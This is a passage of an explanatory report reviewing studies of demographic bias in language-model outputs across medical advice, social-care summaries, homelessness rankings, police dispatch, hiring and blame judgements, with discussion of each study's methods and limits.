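Models can learn from many examples of doctors treating patients unequally. In one American study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45 per cent of women and 56 per cent of men received an opioid painkiller.

The largest test of medical advice, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, appeared in Nature Medicine in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes how the team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with 32 patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for patients described as high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for those described as low-income.

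The models' recommendations differed most on mental health. According to a later review article, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some groups of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender patients as for others. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black or homeless than for the comparison group.

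In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several of the sexual and gender minority labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, compared with 41 to 73 per cent of cases for similar groups with GPT-4o. GPT-5 also rated several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended fewer advanced tests for them.

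*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) found smaller gaps in ten models' advice on 100 cases of stomach and bowel complaints. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients as for patients whose background was not stated, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.49 times as high for people on low incomes. If the models referred 30 per cent of patients with no stated background, they would refer roughly 41, 39 and 39 per cent of these groups. Homeless patients of every race had significantly higher odds, which suggests that housing mattered more than race here.

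Some of these differences might be defensible, since homelessness and unemployment often go with depression and a careful doctor might ask about it. It is harder to defend recommending fewer scans for poorer patients than for richer ones with the same symptoms, or psychiatric screening for every patient with a particular sexual orientation.

#### Pain treatment

The best recent evidence on race and sex alone is more reassuring. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in November 2026, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 56 cases and compared a white man with Black, Hispanic, Asian and white patients of both sexes, identified by either a label or a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without correction, about 69 would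 look significant at the usual threshold by chance alone. In every comparison, ratings of a patient's pain were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale.

The results for opioids are less certain. An initial study of four small models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, larger than the 11-point gap between men and women in the emergency study. It therefore does not show that those models prescribe more fairly than doctors. Young and Matthews did not preregister their analysis either, and they tested mostly small or medium-sized models.

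The most striking finding is that advice varied much more between models than between patients. For the same white male patient, one system chose the higher opioid dose in 6 per cent of answers and another chose it in 93 per cent. A hospital that worried only about bias between patients could overlook this difference.

The two lines of medical research conflict less than they appear to. Omar's team used a wide range of labels, and many of the largest gaps it found involved income, housing, sexuality or gender identity, which the pain study did not test. An emergency triage audit that Young and Matthews describe found the same division. Homelessness, psychiatric history and drug use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. However, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which examined three Chinese models, found that Alibaba's Qwen suggested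 women had less need for pain medication.

### From advice for one person to advice for a government

None of these experiments tested models on writing policy briefs, so applying the results to policy advice is an inference. It assumes that a model uses the same associations when advising individuals and when advising on policy. If a model links women with caring and men with earning when it helps someone negotiate a job offer, it may also do so when an official asks about pay, childcare or health. The results apply more directly where public bodies use models on individual cases, such as to summarise social care files.

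Suppose an official asks how to persuade more women to become builders. A model that followed the pattern in job negotiations would list flexible shifts, parental leave and nursery places first, and pay, bonuses and promotion to site manager further down. Each suggestion would be sensible, and some would meet real needs. But women who leave the trade because they earn too little would gain nothing from a plan that offered only the first three. A model writing a brief on parental leave could make the opposite mistake, treating fathers purely as earners and omitting leave reserved for them. A health plan for homeless people could expand mental health teams but omit the scans these patients also need.

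Two findings support the inference. First, the differences in negotiation advice followed a general distinction between caregivers and breadwinners across 25 terms, which is easier to explain by a broad association than by a quirk of salary advice. Second, in the experiments by Tonneau and colleagues, advice differed more clearly between groups when the group was stated explicitly than when it was implied by a name. Policy requests usually state the group explicitly, as in "single mothers" or "Black workers".

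There are also good reasons to doubt that these differences carry over to policy advice. Policy is about groups, so an official can need averages that would be unfair to apply to one woman. If mothers do most of the childcare in a country, a childcare brief that ignores this would be a bad one. But it would be wrong to assume that every woman wants this arrangement, or that policy cannot change it. Officials also tend to supply figures and documents, and in the experiment by Salinas and colleagues, supplying a relevant figure removed most of the gaps. This helps less when an official is asking which problems to consider in the first place, because there may be no figures yet.

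Researchers could test the inference directly by describing an invented workforce of 40,000 people to a model and asking how the government should improve working conditions. Every request would give the same pay, hours and staff turnover, but half would say that 80 per cent of the workers are women, and the other half that 80 per cent are men. The model might reasonably mention pregnancy or the fit of safety equipment more often for the mostly female workforce. But if it also ranked pay lower among its recommendations, even though the pay figures were the same, the assumptions found in career advice would be affecting its policy advice.

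## What happens when public services use models to summarise, rank or dispatch cases?

A policy takes effect through decisions on individual cases. For example, English councils allocate social care by need, so the policy depends on how social workers judge the files they read. Officials later count and compare the same files to decide what to fund. A biased summary can therefore distort both the decision about one person and the evidence for the next policy.

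### Summaries of care notes

*Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether models summarise the same notes differently for women and men. It used real records from a London council, in which social workers described older people's needs between 2010 and 2020. A language model wrote a second version of each note, changing only the person's sex, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman left out notes about domestic violence and notes that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

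Four models then summarised both versions of each note at six length settings. Two were released in 2024 (Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B) and two in 2019 (Google's T5 and Meta's BART). Together they produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries.

The test applies a standard called counterfactual fairness, which a model meets if:

P(summary | notes, woman) = P(summary | notes, man)

In words, the model should be equally likely to write a given summary whichever sex the notes mention. Because single summaries also vary by chance, Rickman looked for differences across the whole set, in three ways:

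- Two programs rated how positive or negative each summary was. A mixed-effects regression compared the ratings for women and men while giving each note its own baseline, since some notes describe much worse health than others.
- Chi-squared tests, which check whether counts differ by more than chance would explain, compared the number of words on four themes.
- For individual words, Rickman reported a difference only if it passed both a chi-squared test, corrected for the large number of words tested, and a Poisson regression, a method for counts that also allowed for differences between notes.

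Gemma failed the test and Llama 3 passed it. The table shows how often their summaries used words from each theme.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

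Gemma used 5 per cent more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8 per cent more about mental health. Both sentiment programs rated its summaries of men as more negative. In this setting, a negative summary may help the person because it makes their needs look more serious. Llama 3's differences could all be due to chance, and it did not use any individual word significantly more often for one gender than the other.

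Gemma also described men's conditions in more serious terms. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. In one pair, the summary for an 84-year-old man who lived alone mentioned a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The summary of the same notes about a woman read: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

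Not every pair showed such contrasts. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each sex, and "complex" appeared in at most 4.5 per cent of those about men and 2.8 per cent of those about women. A much more common difference was that Gemma often opened summaries of women with a phrase such as "The text describes". It used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. In a short summary, such a phrase can take the place of a diagnosis. One man's summary mentioned a serious fall and a broken bone in his neck, while the woman's said only that the text described her situation and healthcare needs.

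Gemma's summaries for men and women differed because the model omitted women's illnesses, not because it invented illnesses for men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the original notes. Out of about 1.6 million opportunities for a false diagnosis, the four models produced only 18.

The older models made different mistakes. In one woman's summary, BART added that she continued to make "unwise decisions" about her care, but it left this out of the man's. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that could be due to chance. But as Rickman points out, a single sentence like this could affect how a social worker treats someone, whether or not the overall pattern is statistically significant.

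The evidence of gender bias in Gemma is fairly strong, since Rickman found similar results with about 400 invented case notes. The theme counts are the weakest part of the evidence, because the chi-squared test treats every word as independent even though many words come from repeated summaries of the same note, six for each sex. Rickman also did not swap ethnicity, so the study cannot show whether the models treated Black and white people alike.

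It is less clear how the bias would affect women's care. No social worker used the summaries to make a decision, and a visit to the person might correct a misleading first impression. No one compared the models with human summarisers, who may also play down women's needs. Care files can span decades, and people have come to avoidable harm because staff did not know what was in them, so a slightly biased summary could still be better than an unread file.

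### Which models do public bodies use?

Nothing in the study shows that a council used Gemma. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) stated that over half of England's councils used language models to support social workers, but that it was unclear which ones. (It also described the 29,616 summaries as pairs, which doubles the true number.)

Councils that disclose their tools tend to name products. Suffolk County Council's freedom of information response, *Use of AI*, listed pilots of Magic Notes and Formflow, and Microsoft's Copilot as available for general use. A product's name does not reveal which model it runs on, and a supplier can change the model without changing the name. Rickman's results therefore show what could happen in a council and why the choice of model matters, but not what has happened to women in care.

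The Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in the UK, uses a tool to summarise the evidence in new referrals, according to its official record, quoted in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026). OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B writes the text, an Nvidia model describes images and an Amazon model handles the search. About 16 caseworkers use the tool for some 1,200 cases a month, and they still make all the decisions.

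The tool's automatic checks test whether each statement in a summary follows from the passages the search found. Illingworth points out that a summary can pass them even if the search missed a vital page. Gemma's summaries of women could also pass such checks, since they were mostly incomplete rather than false. The service tested the tool on about 140 real cases, but Illingworth found no published figure for its accuracy.

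Other public bodies seem to know little about whether their tools discriminate. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) found no adequate assessment of whether the tools used in British asylum cases do so. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, called current approaches to evaluating these tools "limited and light-touch".

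### Ranking homeless households

A model that ranks cases comes close to making the decision that a summary leaves to its reader. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could decide which homeless households should get scarce housing first. They used confidential questionnaires about 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people in St. Louis, Missouri, from 2021 to 2024.

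To protect the data, the team ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and a DeepSeek model of similar size, on its own computers. A model compared two households at a time and chose which should get the more intensive help. It compared a random 40 per cent of all possible pairs, or about 97,000. An algorithm then used these choices to rank all the households. A household ranked higher when the model chose it, especially over others that were often chosen.

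The team repeated the whole procedure and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a household's two ranks, and N is the number of households. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Both models were strikingly inconsistent:

| Households | Llama 3, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second |
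|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Suppose the top tenth of families, about 70, will get housing. If the scores behind the ranks follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.13 means that only about 10 of the 70 families chosen in the first run would be chosen again in the second, compared with 7 if both groups were drawn by lot.

Pokharel and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with two scores that St. Louis uses to assess need. One is the VI-SPDAT, a vulnerability questionnaire used in over a thousand North American communities, and the other measures medical frailty. The correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.22, so the models' rankings were at most weakly correlated with either score. All of Llama 3's rankings had a slight negative correlation with the VI-SPDAT.

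Last, the team checked how well each ranking matched who received intensive housing help. It measured how often a household that got help ranked above one that did not, so 50 per cent is no better than chance. For single adults, the figure was about 69 per cent for the VI-SPDAT, 62 per cent for Llama 3 and 51 to 52 per cent for DeepSeek. The gap between the VI-SPDAT and Llama 3 is within the margins of error. For families and young people, no ranking, including the official scores, exceeded 57 per cent.

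The official scores are a poor standard for judging the models. Critics say the VI-SPDAT is biased against some groups, and actual decisions depend partly on which homes are free at the time. The models' inconsistency is stronger evidence against them, since two very different rankings of the same households cannot both reflect need.

#### What the rankings show about groups

The study compared single adults, families and young people, but did not break down the results by sex or race. It therefore provides no evidence about whether the models were sexist or racist.

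An unstable ranking can still disadvantage a group without prejudice. In an invented example, women head half of the 1,000 households on a waiting list, but 70 of the 100 households in greatest need. If 100 homes are available, ranking by need would give women 70 of them, while a random ranking would give them about 50 because it ignores need. An audit that changed only the applicant's sex would not detect this disadvantage.

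A separate experiment tested eight models, most of them larger, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on ten pairs of households from public data. Each model usually gave the same answer when asked about the same pair again, so the instability may be a problem of small models or long questionnaires. But the choice of household differed between models. When given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 gave the scarcer, longer-term housing to the higher-risk household 94 per cent of the time, while the other seven more often gave it to the lower-risk one.

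Members of the public split in the same way in an earlier experiment. Some favoured helping those in most danger, and others those most likely to stay housed afterwards. Both views are defensible, but American homelessness services have chosen the first. An agency that let a model decide could reverse that policy by switching to another supplier's model.

### Setting the priority of police calls

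Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. A wrong dispatch decision can send armed officers to the wrong person or leave a victim waiting. Each model read the transcript of an invented emergency call and gave it one of five priorities, from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate specialist response). The researchers instructed the models to judge only the incident.

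The team wrote 15 calls, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Five calls added Islamic dress or a Muslim name, five changed a person's sex, and five described the suspect as a Black man or gave no racial description. Each version went to every model 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 15 × 2 × 11 × 2 × 30 = 19,800 answers. The effect of a detail is:

shift = average priority with the detail − average priority without it

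For sex, the shift is the priority when the person is a woman minus the priority when the person is a man.

In six of the calls, violence was clearly under way, as in a stabbing or a hostage-taking. The average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.015 of a priority level for these calls and 0.207 for the other nine, which were more ambiguous. All 34 cases where a detail moved a model's average by at least half a level came from those nine calls.

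The average size was 0.193 for religion, 0.117 for sex and 0.082 for race. The direction varied from call to call:

| Call | Detail | Shift in English | Shift in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a bag at a subway station | Muslim appearance | +0.39 | +0.23 |
| Man loiters near a monument | Muslim appearance | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Caller was followed home | Victim is a woman | +0.27 | +0.37 |
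| Neighbour has bruises after screaming | Victim is a woman | +0.09 | +0.20 |
| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Suspect is Black | +0.12 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Caller was followed home | Suspect is Black | −0.22 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Bicycle theft | Suspect is Black | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |

A shift of 0.39 would result if 39 in every 100 calls moved up one level and the rest stayed the same. The shift for the abandoned bag fits a stereotype of Muslims as terrorists, but the shift for the monument call does not, and a few models account for most of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority by 1.67 levels in English and 2 levels in Mandarin when the man appeared to be Muslim.

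A higher priority can help or harm a person, depending on their role in the call. It brings help sooner to a woman who has been followed, but it also sends officers sooner to a man who has only forgotten his bag. When the models gave a lower priority to a call about a Black man following someone, the result was more lenient for the suspect but gave the caller less protection.

The average effect of sex was about twice as large in Mandarin (0.154) as in English (0.079), while the average effect of race was about twice as large in English (0.109) as in Mandarin (0.055). A police force that tested a model only in English could miss some of the bias affecting callers who speak another language.

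The calls that mentioned race or religion were compared with a version that mentioned neither, so some of the shift may come from the caller giving any description at all. A version with a white suspect would have shown how much. The number of answers also makes the results look more certain than they are. Guey and colleagues used only ten variations in each call's opening and closing words and switched off the models' randomness, so many of the 30 repeats were nearly the same test.

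No human dispatchers took the test. Other research has found that they, like the models, are less reliable on ambiguous calls, but that they tend to give calls about Black suspects higher priority, whereas the models gave them lower priority.

### How the three settings compare

| | Care summaries | Housing rankings | Police calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group affected | Women | Not tested by sex or race | Muslim and Black suspects, and victims of both sexes |
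| Direction | Gemma understated women's needs | Unstable for all household types | Female victims came first; results for suspects were mixed |
| Effect of model choice | Bias in Gemma, none found in Llama 3 | Both small models unstable; larger ones disagreed about whom to help | Average shift eight times as large for DeepSeek V3.2 as for Llama 4 Maverick |
| Likeness to real use | Real notes, but no known council use of Gemma | Real questionnaires, but small models and no caseworkers | Invented calls and no dispatchers |

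The care study is closest to current practice, because councils already use models to summarise notes. AI systems sort non-emergency calls in parts of the US, but language models for emergency police calls are mostly still at the research stage.

A model can pass a test on one task and still be unsafe for another. Llama 3 8B showed no sex bias when it summarised care notes, but its rankings of homeless families barely agreed with each other. The developer's country also does not help to predict bias. In the police test, the two models with the largest average shifts came from DeepSeek, in China, and Anthropic, in the US.

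The studies also qualify the earlier finding, from advice about prices and salaries, that models rely less on stereotypes when they have relevant facts. When the facts of a police call were clear, the bias almost disappeared. But Gemma's input included all the facts about each woman, and its summaries still left some out, because a summary has to omit something. Adding information to the file does not solve that problem, and may give the model more to choose from.

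### From case records to policy evidence

Small differences between summaries can add up when officials use the summaries as data. Suppose a council cares for 300 women and 300 men with complex needs. If the summaries mention these needs for 90 per cent of the men but only 75 per cent of the women, a planner who counts cases from the summaries will find 270 men and 225 women, or 20 per cent more men than women. If the council then divides specialist places in proportion to those counts, women will get 45 per cent of them instead of half.

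These percentages are invented, and Rickman measured smaller differences in most words. No published study seems to have traced the effect of a biased summary on a budget. But Rickman warns that bias in these models could become part of official records, and such a count would look like neutral evidence.

Police records can distort later policy because dispatch decisions affect what officers find. If a model gives reports of abandoned bags higher priority when the owner looks Muslim, officers will attend more of those calls and write more reports about Muslims. An analyst may later treat these reports as evidence that Muslims pose a greater threat. The same can happen without a language model, since past call records already contain the biases of human dispatchers, as Guey and colleagues note.

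Models can also improve records. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that an AI tool in Swindon cut the time needed to write up a care assessment from 4 hours to 1.5. A social worker could use the time saved to check the record or ask about a need that nobody had mentioned. However, these figures do not show whether the assessments became more complete.

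Errors are easier to correct if the original material survives. Rickman's method works on written notes because a researcher can compare each summary with its source, but it may not work for meetings. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a charity's account of the Ada Lovelace Institute's research, says that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care, and that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have appeared in official records. According to The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026), the audio is not kept. The AI-written record may then be the only detailed account of what the person said.

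The government now also promotes using AI to search case histories and identify gaps in support. If an earlier summary left out a woman's fall and the original no longer exists, a tool that searches her history will not find the fall.

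## When do models favour women or minorities, and what would unbiased advice be?

Gemma played down women's needs in care summaries, and four models advised women to ask for less pay than men. Other experiments, just as large, have found that models favour women. When models choose between a man and a woman for something desirable, they mostly choose the woman, and when they judge a quarrel between a man and a woman, they tend to side with her. Anyone who wants models to give unbiased advice has to account for both sets of results.

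### Choosing between people

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) covers the widest range of decisions. It was published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Rozado tested 20 models on 24 kinds of decision, 12 where it was good to be chosen, such as for a promotion, a mortgage or asylum, and 12 where it was bad, such as for a layoff, an eviction or deportation. Each time, a model read one document about a man and another about a woman, and picked one of the two people. It then received the same documents with the sexes swapped, so that neither sex had the better documents overall.

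In the favourable decisions, the models picked the woman 56.4 per cent of the time. The swap makes this figure easier to interpret. A model that judged only the documents would pick the same document twice, and so choose the woman once and the man once. Let w be the share of document pairs for which a model chose the woman both times, and m the share for which it chose the man both times. Then:

women's share = 1/2 + (w − m)/2

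A share of 56.4 per cent means w was 12.8 percentage points higher than m, so on balance the candidate's sex decided about one pair in eight in the woman's favour. The preference for women was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 favourable scenarios, and both exceptions were medical. The share fell to 54.1 per cent when the documents gave a name but did not state the person's sex.

The unfavourable decisions were almost even, with men picked 51.3 per cent of the time. The only clear difference was in relationship disputes, where the models blamed the man more often. Ethnicity mattered much less, and most models showed no significant difference. White candidates did very slightly worse overall in the favourable decisions, but this gap disappeared when only names indicated ethnicity.

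Rozado released every prompt and answer, so the publisher's politics are no reason to dismiss these results. The experiment is limited, though, because language models wrote all the documents and every decision was a forced choice between two people. In Rozado's earlier work on CVs, the preference for women was not apparent when models rated candidates one at a time. Being listed first also helped a candidate about as much as being a woman did.

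An academic study, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), found a similar lean in hiring, and evidence that it is fairly new. Fourteen models decided whether to invite applicants for about 6,000 real American jobs to a phone interview. The applicants came in pairs with identical CVs but different names. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, invited applicants with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names, and men 1.92 points more often than women. For comparison, a field experiment with large American employers found a 1.6-point gap in favour of white names.

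None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Of the 12 later models tested for sex, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no gap on either measure. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected an old prejudice and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but the evidence for the old prejudice comes from a single model, and the evidence for the move towards neutrality comes mainly from three OpenAI models.

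### Violence and blame

In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) made an early claim that inclusive training had misfired. They ran seven experiments on the OpenAI models of the time. Three of these asked a model to imagine who had written short, misspelt sentences in the style of a schoolchild. GPT-3.5 attributed a sentence about practising football with a cousin called Michael to a girl ten times out of ten. It attributed stereotypically male sentences to girls just over half the time, but stereotypically female sentences to boys only 5 per cent of the time.

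In the other experiments, which concerned violence, GPT-4 rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable various acts would be if they prevented a nuclear apocalypse. Harassing a woman scored 1 in all 50 attempts, while harassing a man averaged 3.34 and sacrificing one person's life 3.61. For torture, the victim's sex made no significant difference. When GPT-4 ranked the same acts by how wrong they were, it did not distinguish between male and female victims.

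Fulgu and Capraro concluded that post-training had probably caused the asymmetry. They reasoned that abuse and harassment, unlike torture, are central to debates about sexism, and that few people would rank harassment as worse than killing. But they did not test a model from before post-training. In an interview for *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases* (Dolan, 2026), Capraro also warned that the results may not describe today's models.

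*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) repeated two of the tasks on ten newer models from nine companies. The earlier result for children's sentences did not hold for most of them. Only Mistral Small 4 and, with weaker evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still attributed boys' sentences to girls more often than the reverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the opposite, and the other five, including GPT-5.5, showed no clear tendency either way.

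The question about preventing a nuclear apocalypse produced a more consistent pattern. The table gives the average acceptability rating for each act, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
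| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Six models rated the abuse of a man as significantly more acceptable than the abuse of a woman, and Mistral Small 4 had a significant gap only for torture. No model had a gap in the opposite direction. The three models without a gap gave the same answer to every question, so their lack of a gap doesn't suggest careful judgement.

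GPT-5.5 protected women from both kinds of violence. This resembles what psychologists call moral chivalry, a human tendency to shield women from harm. A model could have learned it from ordinary text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an exception only for the abuse of women, which fits better with post-training that focused on a politically prominent issue. Bolzoni and Capraro could not test either explanation, because the companies do not disclose how they trained these models. A one-digit answer to such a far-fetched question is also weak evidence of how a model would give advice.

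#### Everyday conflicts

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on something closer to ordinary use. Its benchmark, GAMA-Bench, has 1,298 paired scenarios, written as posts in which someone describes their own bad behaviour and asks for an opinion. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and has spent the money set aside for the bees' winter sugar. Each post has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Ten models replied to the posts, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, also scored each reply for blame, lecturing and sympathy towards the narrator.

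In conflicts between partners, the models placed full blame on male narrators 23 percentage points more often than on female ones. GPT-5.4, for example, fully blamed 90 per cent of men and 68 per cent of women. All ten models fully blamed men more often. In conflicts at work or in public, the average gap was 6 points. Three human annotators compared 200 pairs of replies and mostly agreed with the scoring model about which was harsher.

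The scenarios about couples swapped the sex of both partners, so a man who had wronged a woman became a woman who had wronged a man. The larger gap in these scenarios may therefore mean that the models were harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. The public scenarios changed only the narrator's sex, so their gap of 6 points is a cleaner measure of harshness towards men.

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, separated the two causes. They rewrote 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, making one version for each of the four combinations of the two people's sexes. Changing one person's sex altered 5 to 19 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the model, and about two-thirds of those changes favoured women.

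Across four models, making the narrator a woman reduced the odds that the narrator was blamed by 9 to 52 per cent. Making the *other* person a woman had a much larger effect, multiplying those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because of the rent and the student debt. All four models found him blameless when the partner was his boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was his girlfriend. That swap also turns a same-sex couple into a mixed-sex one, but a smaller effect remained in posts that were not about couples. Much of the apparent harshness towards men therefore seems to be protection of the women they deal with.

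### Did post-training overcorrect?

Overcorrection means that training intended to remove one prejudice creates the opposite one. The best test compares a model before and after post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) made this comparison for ten pairs of models. The models chose between job applicants in 177 occupations, using CVs that stated each applicant's sex, race and disability status.

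Their results imply that post-training raised women's advantage over equally qualified men from under 3 per cent to over 13 per cent, and Black applicants' advantage over white ones from about 2 to 10 per cent. With a 13 per cent advantage, the model picks the woman from an otherwise equal pair about 53 times in 100. The penalty for disabled applicants grew from about 3 per cent to about 8.

This is good evidence that post-training strengthened the preference for women, but it does not quite fit the usual explanation of overcorrection. The models already leaned slightly towards women and Black applicants before post-training, so in this task there was no prejudice against them to reverse. Their choices also depended little on anything in the CVs, and a model that chooses almost at random cannot show much bias. Post-training increased the weight of qualifications such as education and experience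 by 235 to 352 per cent. The advantages of women and Black applicants grew only somewhat faster, by 396 and 413 per cent, and the disability penalty grew more slowly, by 152 per cent. Some of the increase in these advantages may therefore have come from the models becoming more responsive to the contents of applications in general.

The disability penalty also shows that post-training does not favour every disadvantaged group. Wang and colleagues examined the safety examples used to post-train Olmo 3, an open model, and found that those arguing for equal standing were 34 per cent rarer for disability than for sex, and 40 per cent rarer than for race. This could explain the difference, but nobody has retrained the model with more examples about disability to test this.

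Whether these gaps make hiring less fair depends on what the model replaces. Wang and colleagues compared post-trained models with human employers, taking the employer figures from a review of 169 field experiments. Employers gave Black applicants 32 per cent fewer positive responses than white applicants, while the models gave them 9 per cent more. Disabled applicants received 41 per cent fewer than other applicants from employers and 6 per cent fewer from the models. Women received 4 per cent more than men from employers and 13 per cent more from the models. On these numbers, the models come closer than employers to equal treatment by race and disability, but are further from it by sex.

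In the only before-and-after comparison on blame, post-training seems to have widened the gap between men and women mostly where a woman was the person affected. Si and colleagues tested a small Qwen3 model on conflicts between partners. Before post-training, it placed full blame on 19 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women. A post-trained version placed full blame on 49 per cent of men and 23 per cent of women. In public conflicts, the gap was about 10 points before post-training and 13 points after.

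### How can a model favour women and still advise them to ask for less?

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models can favour women in hiring but offer them lower pay. Seven older models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, assessed the same 120 CVs. They were asked separately whether to hire the person, how qualified the person was, and what to pay. Overall, the models were about 14 per cent more likely to hire women and mostly rated them as better qualified, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. The pay gap was small, under 3 cents in the dollar across all industries.

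A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, shows a similar split between tasks. In the salary study by Born and colleagues, it had the largest gap in men's favour of the four models tested, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested both models on applications in a Japanese setting. Claude clearly scored women higher than equally qualified men, while Llama showed no significant preference. Comparing American salary advice with Japanese hiring is not ideal, but it suggests that a model's bias in one task doesn't reliably predict its bias in another.

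The simplest explanation is that the tasks differ. In a partial test of this, the same models produced opposite gaps in hiring and pay from the same CVs, but that result does not explain why the two should differ.

Another explanation is that post-training targets some behaviours and misses others. Törnberg suggested that developers train against name-based discrimination in hiring because it is easy to audit. Few people check which salary a chatbot tells a woman to request. Wang and colleagues tested the first half of this explanation and found that post-training increases the preference for women in hiring. Nobody seems to have tested the second half by comparing a model's salary advice before and after post-training.

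A third possibility is that protecting women and underpaying them come from the same stereotype. Psychologists use the term benevolent sexism for the view that women are kind, dependent and in need of care. This view can hold women back even when it flatters them, because people seldom give someone more money or authority for being likeable. Sharma and colleagues found signs of it when they asked the models about the other person in each conflict. When they made that person a woman, the models rated her as more vulnerable and more deserving of sympathy, but also as having less control over the situation. Each rating changed by about half a point or less on a ten-point scale.

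A model that associates women with vulnerability might well blame a man who let his girlfriend down, and also suggest childcare support to a woman where it would suggest share options to a man. That would explain both sets of results, but Sharma and colleagues describe their ratings as exploratory, and no experiment has shown that one stereotype causes both the protection and the lower salary advice. Researchers could test this directly by weakening the association inside a model and checking whether the gaps in blame and salary both shrink.

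### Three standards of fairness

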